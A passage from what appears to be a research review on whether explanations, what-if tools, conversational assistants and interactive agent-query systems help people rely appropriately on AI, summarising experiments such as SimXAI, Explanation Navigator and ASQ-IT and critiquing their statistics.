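Gagan Bansal and co-authors (2021), not the Bansal of the two-phase test, suspected that people could add little in earlier experiments because the AI was far more accurate than they were. They chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. Liu and colleagues report that people scored about 82% and the AI 84% on judging whether beer reviews were positive, and about 58% and 65% on questions from a law-school admission test. Teams beat the AI alone, but *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reports that explanations did not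 reliably improve team performance. Participants who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence did about as well as those who also saw explanations.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. MIT Sloan, Malone's business school, reports that human-AI teams did significantly worse on average than the better of the person and the AI. Combinations were more promising in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. Neither explanations nor confidence scores affected how well the combinations worked, according to a passage quoted in Big Medium's article of the same name.

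That finding is an average over many kinds of explanation and task, so some explanations could still help in some settings. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, when researchers mostly tested static explanations, so the average shows little about what-if tools.

A more recent trial, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), had a similar result. People solved 24.6% of a set of visual reasoning puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI's answers. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities gave no detectable further benefit. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its probability found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for people who read explanations written by a language model. But the probability group also agreed with the AI less often when it was right (75.8% compared with 84.2%).

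Newer experiments have not repeated Liu and colleagues' comparison. In the counterfactual studies described earlier, either the software chose the changes or the researchers did not measure decisions. The case against what-if tools as decision aids therefore depends heavily on tests of one console, with simple models and people who had no professional experience of the tasks.

### Knowing what the model will say and whether it is right

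A loan officer who understands the bank's formula perfectly can predict all its decisions, but to improve on them she must know something the formula leaves out. Suppose the formula is wrong on 20 of 100 applications, and five of those errors are refusals of good customers with large savings, which it ignores. To correct these errors, the officer has to know that savings matter, notice them in the file and be willing to overrule the formula. If she notices four of the five and overrules the formula on three, accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. If she also overrules it to approve three people with savings who then fail to repay, accuracy falls back to 80%.

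A what-if screen may help a user notice that it has no field for savings, but she still has to know from elsewhere that savings matter.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe this as a difference between the model's decision boundary, which separates the cases it approves from those it refuses, and the task's, which separates the cases that deserve approval from those that don't. Probing reveals the model's boundary, but to find an error, a user must compare it with her own idea of the task's boundary, which may be wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that users need a mental model of the AI's error boundary, the conditions under which it makes mistakes.

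Liu and colleagues' pilot shows how knowing the model's reasoning can mislead someone. The pretrial model treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would comply with the terms of release, but one student thought it should be the other way round. Liu and colleagues suggest that people accused of serious crimes may be more careful because they face worse consequences. If so, a user who overrules the model because of this pattern will make worse decisions.

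The bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues measured prediction and judgement in the same 274 people. In the prediction test described earlier, people who saw pictures of similar birds predicted the AI's wrong answers 34 percentage points more accurately than people who saw highlighted pixels, when the pictures matched the AI's answer. In the judgement test, participants named the bird themselves, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer.

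| Explanation | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 88.8% |
| Highlighted pixels | 61.4% | 65.5% | 83.7% |
| Similar birds | 58.1% | 65.4% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 72.7% |

People who saw pictures of similar birds, with or without highlighting, gave up right answers significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. The pictures made the AI's wrong answers easier to predict and apparently also more convincing. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the pictures helped people predict the AI's answers better than highlighted pixels did, but the difference in giving up right answers was significant only in comparison with no explanation. The pictures could also give away the answer in the prediction test.

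### Information about the model's errors

Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while using an AI to judge incomes or biographies. They first decided 16 cases alone, then again with the AI's predictions. For half of the cases, they saw how much each attribute or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

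| Condition | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With feature contributions | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Participants overruled the AI for three main reasons. Some had a strong opinion about the case, like the man who knew that truck drivers can be well paid. Others disagreed with the weight the AI gave to a feature, or saw signs that the prediction was unreliable.

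The similar cases were particularly useful for recognising unreliable predictions. Across both tasks, participants saw 78 wrong predictions accompanied by similar cases. They reached the right answer 20 times out of 23 when the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases, but only 9 times out of 33 when it had been right about both. Participants could see from these cases where the AI made mistakes, which they could not have learned from feature contributions alone.

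Chen and colleagues call this complementary performance, but the result depends on how they chose the cases. They deliberately included extra errors, so the AI was right on 62.5% of cases instead of its normal 80.8% for incomes and 75.4% for biographies. If the AI had been right at its normal rates, and participants had responded to right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, the teams would have scored about 81% and 76%, almost exactly what the AI achieves alone. Showing similar cases still looks better than showing feature contributions, but 26 participants are too few to establish by how much.

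A what-if screen could include the same information by showing real people with known outcomes next to each altered profile. An officer who raised an applicant's income to 44 would then see both the model's decision and whether past borrowers with similar figures had repaid.

### When would a benefit be more likely?

Defenders of what-if tools can reply that these tasks left little room for improvement. That room can be roughly estimated from Liu and colleagues' figures. On familiar pretrial cases, people alone were right 60.9% of the time and the model 68.4%. If people's judgements matched the model's equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, they matched on about 80% of cases. Of every 100 cases, the model got about 32 wrong, and people would have been right on only about 6 of those. Someone who always knew whether to trust the model or their own first judgement would therefore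 be right about 75% of the time.

On unfamiliar pretrial cases, agreement was about 10 points lower, which puts the same ceiling at around 70%, or 15 points above the model. But nobody could expect to reach it, because people whose judgements are close to coin tosses will often be right by luck where the model is wrong, and they can't tell which of their guesses to trust.

Comparable accuracy is therefore not enough. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* identifies two further factors: how strongly the person's errors correlate with the AI's, since two judges who make the same mistakes can't correct each other, and how well confidence distinguishes right judgements from wrong ones (metacognitive sensitivity).

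People and AI are more likely to make different errors if they have different information. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), two models predicted house prices about equally well. One used only four features that people could interpret, while the other also had access to two that they couldn't. People improved their own estimates more with the second model, which gave them information they didn't already have. To improve on a model, a person needs information that the model lacks. A judge who has spoken to a defendant may have some, but a crowdworker reading the model's seven inputs has at most some general knowledge to add.

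Readers of biographies had an advantage over the model because they could follow the sentences, while it only counted words. But the model was right on 84.1% of familiar texts. If people overrode 5% of its correct predictions, accuracy would fall by about 4 percentage points, and they would have to correct 26% of its wrong predictions to make up for that.

Users are also more likely to benefit when they can check an answer easily. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and co-authors, which found that explanations can reduce overreliance when they are easier to understand, and that people use them more when accuracy is better rewarded. A probe can provide such a check if the user already knows how the output should respond. In one training example from the biography task, the word "she" counted towards "teacher". A participant could delete the word, knowing that a person's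 profession doesn't depend on the pronoun. If the prediction changed, the participant would have good reason to doubt it, but would still have to work out the right profession. Participants predicting whether a defendant will appear in court have no similar check.

People should have more to contribute on unfamiliar cases, because the model's patterns may no longer apply. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gap between teams and model did narrow on these cases, partly because the researchers chose the age and length limits that made the models' accuracy fall most. People were also less accurate on unfamiliar defendants.

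Users can take advantage of cases unfamiliar to the model only if they recognise them. The console displays predictions for 20-year-old and 40-year-old defendants in the same way, so users cannot tell from it that the model was trained only on people aged 25 or over. Liu and colleagues suggest showing users how similar each case is to the training data.

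## Does asking questions in conversation work better than a dashboard?

A dashboard puts different kinds of explanation, such as feature contributions and counterfactuals, on separate tabs, and users have to work out which tab answers their question. A conversational assistant lets them ask the question and finds the explanation for them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two and found no clear advantage for the assistant in how well people understood a loan model or how well they made decisions with its help.

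### From a typed question to an operation

Suppose the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 types "Would you approve me if I earned 44?" The software then takes four steps:

1. It chooses an operation, in this case changing a feature and rerunning the model.
2. It fills in the details: her application, the feature "income" and the value 44.
3. It runs the operation, which gives a score of 10.
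4. It puts the result into words, for example "With an income of 44, the model would approve your application."

Other questions lead to other operations on the same loan formula:

| Typed question | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How do people with debts above 20 fare? | Filter the cases and count the decisions | The share of them that the model approves |
| What counted against me? | Compute feature contributions | Income took off 5 points and debt 4, compared with the average applicant |
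| What would get me approved? | Search for a counterfactual | A debt of 12.5 |

TalkToModel (Slack and co-authors, 2023) is a well-known early example. As Nguyen, Wang and colleagues explain in *SIMXAI* (2026), it translates questions into a formal grammar written for one dataset. A fairly small language model, trained on artificial questions paired with the right operations, does the translating. Templates then turn the results into sentences. TalkToModel can handle some follow-up questions because the grammar has operators for reusing the previous filter or operation.

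TalkToModel mishandles other questions. In one conversation about a diabetes model, the user asked what the model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and then "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105 and reported a prediction of diabetes. The prediction came from the model, but it was for a patient the user hadn't asked about. The reply mentioned both values, so an attentive user could have noticed the error.

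Nguyen and colleagues replaced TalkToModel's grammar and templates with a single larger language model in a new layer called SimXAI. It reads the whole conversation and chooses among 11 functions, which cover question types from the bank that Liao and colleagues compiled at IBM. If a question lacks a detail, SimXAI looks for it earlier in the conversation or asks the user. The functions still compute every prediction and explanation. In the diabetes conversation, SimXAI correctly changed glucose to 105.

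### Where an answer can lose its tie to the model

A template can hardly misstate a result, because it only inserts computed values into fixed text. A language model writes its own sentences, so there are several ways its answer can misdescribe the model it is meant to explain.

A conversational system may run the wrong operation. SimXAI chose the right function for 86% of single questions. In two sets of longer conversations, it chose the right function for 92.5% and 96% of questions, but those sets were small and another language model had written them.

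SimXAI lets the language model answer from its own knowledge, without running any operation, when it judges that no function is needed. That is fine if the user asks what "counterfactual" means. But if she asks why the bank refused her a loan, the reply may be a plausible account of lending in general that isn't based on the bank's model.

Finally, the assistant may add something to the result. Suppose the applicant asks what counted against her and the assistant writes, "Your income was the main problem, so try to earn more." The first half reports the feature contributions, but no operation produced the advice in the second half, and repaying a thousand of debt would help her more than earning an extra thousand.

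In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, 93.6% of SimXAI's answers about one model and 91.5% about another were faithful to the function's output. If mistakes in choosing functions and in reporting their results were independent, about one answer in eight would involve at least one such mistake. The tests also did not check whether the function's output was correct. If a local surrogate describes the model badly, a faithful answer will repeat the error.

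### Three ways conversation could help

Conversation might make the same information easier to find, lead people to ask better questions, or correct their misunderstandings. An experiment that changes all three at once can't show which one mattered.

| Possible benefit | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Easier access to the same information | An assistant against a dashboard with the same explanations |
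| Better choice of question | The same assistant with and without suggestions about what to ask |
| Correction of misunderstanding | The same assistant and explanations, with and without a warning when the user reads too much into one |

### Loan decisions with five kinds of help

He and colleagues gave 306 people ten loan applications with 11 features each. Participants judged each application alone, then saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. The AI was right on seven of the ten. The researchers compared five groups:

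- The control group (61 people) saw only the recommendation.
- The dashboard group (61) also had five explanation tools behind tabs: feature contributions, a counterfactual, a what-if tool, a path through a decision tree, and plots of how each feature affects predictions in general.
- The button group (62) got the same five tools through a chat window, where they picked questions from buttons and menus.
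- The prompted group (61) had the same chat window, which also encouraged them to check the three features they had named as most important in their first decision.
- The language-model group (61) typed questions to GPT-4, which used the five tools to answer.

Only the last group could ask questions in their own words. He and colleagues added this group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan and recruited its members separately, so differences between it and the other groups may partly reflect who took part.

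They report people's accuracy and how often people agreed with the AI overall. Since the AI was right 70% of the time, we can calculate from these two figures how often people followed its advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

| Group | Minutes | Accuracy | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 22 | 62% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
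| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 86% | 85% | 29% |
| Buttons | 52 | 67% | 90% | 87% | 23% |
| Prompted | 45 | 64% | 85% | 85% | 26% |
| Language model | 62 | 63% | 87% | 93% | 11% |

Every group was less accurate than the AI alone, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. All four kinds of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Only the button group was significantly better than the control group at switching from their own wrong answer to the AI's correct one (60% of the time, compared with 35%). The dashboard group switched 50% of the time, which was not significantly different from the button group.

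The fluent answers did not reduce overreliance and may have increased it. When the AI's advice was wrong, people with the language model kept their own right answer significantly less often than people with the dashboard. They also followed wrong advice at least as often as right advice, so there is no evidence from their final decisions that they could tell the two apart. But He and colleagues report no significant difference between the language-model and button groups, which is the closer comparison for judging the effect of fluency. The percentages in the last column are also imprecise, because the AI was wrong on only three applications.

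Some participants asked the language model whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy. None of the five tools gives an independent opinion on that. If the language model agrees with the AI's recommendation, a user may treat the agreement as a second opinion, although it is based on no new evidence about the applicant.

### Objective understanding, self-reports and trust

He and colleagues measured objective understanding by asking people which three features had most influenced their own decision and comparing their answers with SHAP's ranking for that case. Someone who named SHAP's top three in order would score 1. With the simplest version of the formula, random choices would score about 0.59 on average.

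*Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023) gives the averages for the first four groups. It is a master's thesis on the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication. The control group averaged 0.79, and the dashboard, button and prompted groups each averaged 0.88. With groups of this size, the data are consistent with a difference of at most about 0.03 in either direction between the dashboard and the buttons. The language-model group scored significantly lower than the other three groups with explanations.

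This is a narrow test of understanding. Participants could copy SHAP's ranking from the screen and didn't have to predict what the model would do with a new application. The control group's score also suggests that people could earn much of the score using ordinary knowledge of lending. People with higher scores made more accurate decisions, but they also agreed with the AI more often, which by itself tends to raise accuracy when the AI is more accurate than they are.

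Self-reported understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard, button and prompted groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, the button group rated their understanding of the important features slightly higher than the dashboard group did (4.24 against 4.09), but rated their understanding of why the system gave its explanations slightly lower (3.95 against 4.13). People who said they understood the features better were no more accurate, and they gave up right answers more often. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth but did not measure it directly.

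Explanations raised trust, and conversation did not raise it further. Average ratings of how understandable and predictable the AI was were 3.18 in the control group, 3.67 with the dashboard, 3.78 with buttons and 3.79 with prompts. The language-model group's trust ratings fell between those of the control group and the other three groups, but these differences were not significant. Aishwarya found that the dashboard and button groups had significantly higher general trust in the AI than the control group, but He and colleagues no longer found this after adjusting for how trusting participants were to begin with and their experience with technology.

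He and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the conversational interface can lead to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that conversation improves understanding. Kruschel and colleagues cite it as evidence that conversation helps people find information faster, although the button group spent 18 minutes longer on the study than the dashboard group.

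The prompted group had the same assistant as the button group and differed only in the suggestions, so comparing the two tests whether better questions help. The suggestions made no significant difference to trust or reliance. But they were only one way of steering people, and they pointed towards features people already had in mind rather than ones they had overlooked.

The interface did affect which questions people asked. People in the button and prompted groups opened the plots of a feature's general effect about 14 times each on average, while those in the language-model group opened them 3.6 times and asked more about counterfactuals, feature contributions and what-if changes. He and colleagues suggest that the fixed order of the buttons steered people towards the plots. People in the language-model group sent about 32 messages each, and around 40% of the group's messages used one of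 the five questions the interface suggested.

### Looking up an answer and learning from it

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether an assistant that interprets users' questions better also helps them find more correct answers. Thirty lay participants each used the original TalkToModel and the version with SimXAI, in random order. Both versions used the same diabetes data, predictive model and explanation tools. With each assistant, participants answered nine multiple-choice questions about the data and the model's predictions, such as which feature mattered most for a patient or what the model would predict if the patient's glucose fell.

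| Measure | TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Chat turns per person | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Minutes | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| "Unable to answer" | 24 | 24 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 19 |

The last two rows suggest how conversations break down. With each assistant, participants said 24 times that they couldn't answer a question. But with the original TalkToModel they also gave 100 wrong answers (attempted answers minus correct ones). Users may not notice when an assistant fluently answers a different question, whereas a reply such as "I don't understand" tells them that something has failed. Nguyen and colleagues also planned to look at repeated and rephrased questions, but the only count of breakdowns they report is the number of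 unanswered questions.

The study shows that access to the same information depends heavily on how well the assistant interprets questions. It doesn't establish that people understood the model better, which the paper's subtitle suggests they did, because participants had the assistant open while answering and some questions concerned only the data, such as how many features it contained. The study also didn't include a dashboard. Dashboard users might have done as well as people with SimXAI, because someone who picks glucose from a menu can't have the change applied to body mass index by mistake.

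In a pilot study, Kruschel and colleagues tested what people remembered once they could no longer use an assistant. All 42 participants saw the same plots of how the bicycle-rental model used weather, time and season. One group could also question the assistant, which was built on an OpenAI language model and had access to the rental model. The other group could read fixed questions and answers on the topics the assistant was designed to cover.

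Participants first practised with feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly. They then predicted rentals for new cases without help and answered questions about the model and its faults.

| Measure | Assistant | Fixed text | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (model alone) |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
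| Faults identified correctly | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change this, because the differences were so small. But their test results imply a 95% interval of roughly −9 to +15 percentage points for the assistant's effect on model understanding, so the pilot doesn't rule out either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

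People in both groups predicted rentals better than the faulty model, but every participant had plots, feedback and some form of help, so the help may not have improved their predictions. Kruschel and colleagues plan a full study that varies these three elements separately and includes people who get no help. They also plan to add a black-box condition, shorten the introduction to the model and use a more realistic share of errors. Since participants seem to have made only modest use of the help, the researchers will look for ways to encourage its use and will analyse logs of what people ask.

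In *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, Lomo and Singh (2025) also plan to compare dialogue with static visual explanations in a task where people try to detect deception. They expect dialogue to help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but they have not yet reported results.

### Correcting what people read into an explanation

An assistant can also respond to a misunderstanding that a question reveals. Suppose the applicant is looking at curves that show how her score would change with her income and with her debt. The debt curve is steeper, but her income lowered her score more than her debt did. If she asks whether debt was the main reason for her low score, she has misread the curves, which show what further changes would do, not how much each feature contributed to her current score.

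In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about such curves and two other explanations of a model that scored requests for a higher credit limit. All nine inferred how important features were from the shape of the curves. Seven assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual were the ones that mattered most to the original score.

The researchers then showed them all three explanations together on a dashboard, which had the information needed to answer every question. Participants often relied on one favourite explanation and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A conversational assistant that only supplied the right explanation didn't reliably help either. Someone can receive the right information and keep the misunderstanding, as one participant did who read about feature importance and still thought the features in the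 counterfactual were the important ones. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built Explanation Navigator, an assistant that checks each question against a list of what the current explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the assistant says why and shows one that can.

They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either feature contributions or curves for two sample applicants. One group had only the explanation and a short note on what it communicates. A second had an assistant that pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer a question, but offered no alternative. The third had the full Navigator. People with an assistant had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant. Everyone then answered questions about two new applicants without an assistant. For six of the ten questions,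 the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of those six questions answered correctly | Feature contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Assistant that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

All the differences between the three groups were significant for both kinds of explanation. On the four questions that the explanation could answer, scores were about 13 percentage points higher with the Navigator than with the explanation alone. This suggests that people didn't do better simply because the assistant had taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often, which should have lowered their scores on those questions.

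Part of the gain over the explanation-only group may come from extra time, since people with an assistant spent about 16 minutes on the study and those without one spent about 10. Time can't explain much of the difference between the two assistants, because people spent about as long with each and asked about as many questions. Participants had to ask at least 10 questions and asked about 12 on average, so people who are free to ignore the assistant may benefit much less.

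The experiment tested whether people could read an explanation correctly, not whether they could predict the model's behaviour or make better decisions with it. It also had no group that received the additional explanations without being told what was wrong with their first interpretation. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because the interviews had suggested that additional explanations alone don't reliably correct misreadings. But without comparing such a group with the full Navigator, we can't tell how much the correction itself adds.

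## Does exploring an acting agent help people supervise it or work with it?

The dashboards and assistants described so far explain models that give one output per case. A system that drives a car takes a series of actions, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Researchers call such a system an agent, and they call its rule for choosing an action in each situation a policy. To supervise an agent, a person has to predict when its policy will cause problems, while to work alongside one, she has to predict what it will do and plan her own actions accordingly.

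A single action reveals little about an agent's policy. If a self-driving car stays in its lane behind a lorry, it may do so every time, or only when the next lane is full. Prediction errors also add up. Someone who predicts each action correctly 95% of the time will get all 20 actions in a sequence right only 36% of the time, if her errors are independent. Even a full recording shows only the path the agent took. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that doses insulin, where a record of the doses rarely makes clear how the patient would have fared with different ones.

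An agent's behaviour can also depend on its partner. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested a publicly available AI teammate in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup. When the human fetched and carried ingredients separately, as the AI did, the pair scored 40. When the human passed ingredients across a counter instead, the AI stood still for about 80% of the rest of the game and the pair scored 0. Someone who had watched only the first game would have had no reason to expect the AI to stand still in the second.

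Few experiments have tested whether exploring an agent helps people supervise it or work with it, and most are small. They suggest that exploration can help people test a suspicion about an agent, but give little evidence that it raises team scores unless people can also change the agent.

### Searching an agent's recorded behaviour

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) describes a system that lets people search an agent's behaviour for the situations they want to see. The main example is a simulated car on a four-lane highway. Before anyone uses the system, the researchers run the agent many times and store each run frame by frame. An expert then chooses predicates, simple statements that are true or false of a frame, such as "the car is in lane 1" or "the car is behind another car". Software works out which predicates hold in each frame.

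The user fills in drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start and end and, optionally, what should change or stay the same in between. The menus allow 30,000 queries. In pilot studies, Amitai and colleagues let people type whatever they wanted to see, but requests such as "The Frog can jump longer" (about an agent that played Frogger) were too vague for software to process.

Suppose a user wants to see how the car crosses the highway in traffic. She chooses a start in lane 1 behind another car, an end in lane 4, and the constraint that the car stays behind another car throughout. ASQ-IT turns her choices into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

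(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

The symbol ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame", and U means "until". The first frame must show the car in lane 1 behind another car. From the next frame, the car must stay behind another car up to and including the frame in which it reaches lane 4.

A stored run might contain these seven frames:

| Frame | Lane | Behind another car? |
|---|---|---|
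| 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 7 | 4 | No |

The software reads the run forwards to the first frame where a matching clip could end, frame 6. It then reads backwards until it finds a possible start, frame 3, extracts frames 3 to 6 as a clip, and continues searching from frame 7. If the road ahead of the car had been clear in frame 5, nothing in this run would have matched. Real clips are longer, and the software shows the user up to four at a time, chosen at random from all the matches.

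### Recorded clips and new runs

ASQ-IT retrieves recorded behaviour and never puts the agent in a new situation. If a query returns no clips, that could mean the agent avoids the behaviour or that the situation never came up in the stored runs.

Specifying an end also filters out the times the agent did something else. Suppose the car is in lane 1 behind another car 100 times and then crosses to lane 4 in five of them. The query above returns only those five, so a user might think the car usually crosses the highway. To see what it usually does, she has to leave the end open.

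In the researchers' second study, one participant asked ASQ-IT for clips that ended with the agent in lane 1, to challenge the agent and perhaps see it fail. The experimenter had to explain that ASQ-IT shows only clips that satisfy the query, so this query could never show the agent failing to reach lane 1.

A simulator can instead start the agent in a situation the user sets up. As with the loan applicant's what-if question, the user can move one car, leave everything else alone and compare the two runs. She can also create rare situations that are missing from the stored runs. However, the results are only as realistic as the simulator, and she may set up situations the agent will never meet. If the traffic behaves randomly, she needs several runs to see what usually happens.

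An explanation can also keep the situation the same and change the agent's action. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2024) report in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* that participants performed significantly better when this kind of explanation was combined with a second one.

### Finding a fault

Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people without AI training could use ASQ-IT's menus. They recruited 40 people online and excluded two who finished unusually fast. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions in which they matched queries with clips or descriptions. They did better than chance on every question, and about 90% of answers were correct on four of the six. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the query's constraint. So laypeople can learn the query language, but none of the questions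 tested whether they understood the agent.

The second study tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find a fault. The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects clips of situations it rates as important. HIGHLIGHTS users could page through 40 varied clips but could not ask for others, so their explanation was static.

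In a warm-up task, participants had to say which of four events made the agent change its behaviour. All eight ASQ-IT users found the right one by querying each event in turn. HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for the events to appear, and mostly chose the one they had seen most often.

For the main task, the researchers built a faulty agent out of two others. One drove normally until the car was in lane 2 with another car below it on the screen. This was the trigger for the other agent to take over and try to hit other cars. Participants watched two clips of the fault and suggested what might have triggered it. They then tested their suggestions with their system and gave a final answer. The exact trigger scored 3 points, a list of suggestions that included it scored 2, and a partly correct answer scored 1.

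| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among first suggestions | 2 people | 4 people |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 people | 1 person |
| Average score for first suggestions | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Median number of clips watched while testing | 24 | 30 |

Amitai and colleagues see a clear advantage for ASQ-IT, but 13 people are too few to establish one. If the two systems were equally good, ASQ-IT would still lead by at least this much on exact final answers about a third of the time. The change in average scores also exaggerates the difference, because three HIGHLIGHTS users scored 2 for a list that included the trigger and could not keep that score when the final answer had to be a single suggestion.

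Of the five ASQ-IT users who thought of the right trigger, four kept it, compared with one of the four HIGHLIGHTS users who thought of it. ASQ-IT users could test a suspected trigger by asking for clips that contained it, and then for clips with another car below but the agent in a different lane. HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't make that comparison deliberately, and three of them gave up the right answer for a vaguer one. Their clips also tended to show moments close to a crash and didn't always include the event that caused it.

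ASQ-IT users gave better final answers without watching more clips, so the number of examples can't explain the difference. But no group saw a fixed page of clips with and without each suspected trigger, which might have worked just as well.

The study provides no evidence that ASQ-IT improved calibration. The researchers judged that six of the eight ASQ-IT users and four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had adjusted their confidence in a justified way. At least one ASQ-IT user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

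The first author sat with all the participants and encouraged them to think aloud. Amitai and colleagues argue that this affected both groups equally, but people learning the more complicated system probably had more to gain from his clarifications. An earlier paper, Amitai, Avni and Amir's *ASQ-IT* (2023), describes what appear to be the same 13 people, so the later paper doesn't count as a replication.

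### Reading about a teammate or practising with it

People who work with an agent have to decide who does what, often with little time to think. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested how best to prepare people for this. Sixty people, most of them experienced video-game players, each flew an aircraft in a simulated surveillance mission while an agent flew another. The team earned 10 points for identifying each target and 5 for identifying each hostile target's weapon, but to identify a weapon, an aircraft had to fly within the weapon's range and risk damage.

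Players could leave the agent in automatic mode, set its priorities or steer it directly. Before the mission, the researchers prepared three groups of 20 people differently:

- The document group read six pages about the agent's decision rules, strengths and weaknesses.
- The practice group played a training round with the agent and could try out commands without risk.
- The control group learned only how to give commands.

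Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes with the agent and took a three-question quiz about what it would do in particular situations.

| | Document | Practice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Correct quiz answers out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

Average scores were almost the same, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a difference of 100 points. Bowers and colleagues didn't measure how well the player or the agent did alone, so the scores can't show complementary performance.

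The differences in quiz scores were not significant either. At least one question had only two possible answers. If all three did, people could have averaged 1.5 by guessing, which is what the control group scored. A three-question quiz is also a crude measure, and even the control group had spent 16 minutes with the agent before taking it, so any differences in understanding at the start of the mission may have shrunk.

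Participants did best on questions about behaviour they could watch. In the practice group, 89% knew whether the agent would make detours to nearby targets on its way to an area, compared with 80% of the document group. Fewer than half of any group correctly answered a question about how the agent chose an area to search. The agent gave priority to an area only if it had at least seven more targets than any other, and the quiz described a lead of six. People could hardly infer that exact threshold by watching the agent. Most participants said the formulas behind the agent's priorities were too complex to use during play.

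The groups' strategies differed more clearly than their scores, especially in the first two rounds. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage, so it made sense to send the agent after weapons while the player identified targets from a safe distance. People who read the document or practised gave this order more often than the control group, which moved towards the strategy later. The document group adopted it fastest, although eight of its members said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read.

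The document group then became too cautious. A player who identified every target and avoided all damage scored about 1,300 points. To score much more, the team had to finish early for a time bonus. The agent could not identify all the weapons in time by itself, so the player had to take risks too. Many players who tried this lost more points from damage than they gained, but the best players finished early and stayed healthy. Most of those who left all the risk to the agent had read the document, which may be why the document group's scores varied less, though the difference in variation was not significant.

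The practice group experimented more, using the automatic mode more than the other groups did in the first two rounds. Eight of its members said the mode was effective, compared with two people in the other groups. Six people in those other groups were reluctant to try it because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment during the mission. But the practice group tended to describe what the agent did rather than how it made decisions, and reported a weaker understanding of its internal processes. They also reported more effort and frustration.

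Controlling the agent more closely did not necessarily improve supervision. Seven players steered it so closely that they neglected their own aircraft. They often felt overwhelmed, took heavy damage or failed the round. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured training and free exploration, but did not test that combination.

### Editing a teammate's policy

Paleja and colleagues let people change their AI teammate as well as observe it. Fifty people played four rounds of Overcooked in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the two cooks to pass each other ingredients and dishes. In the other, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more points and were easier to make together.

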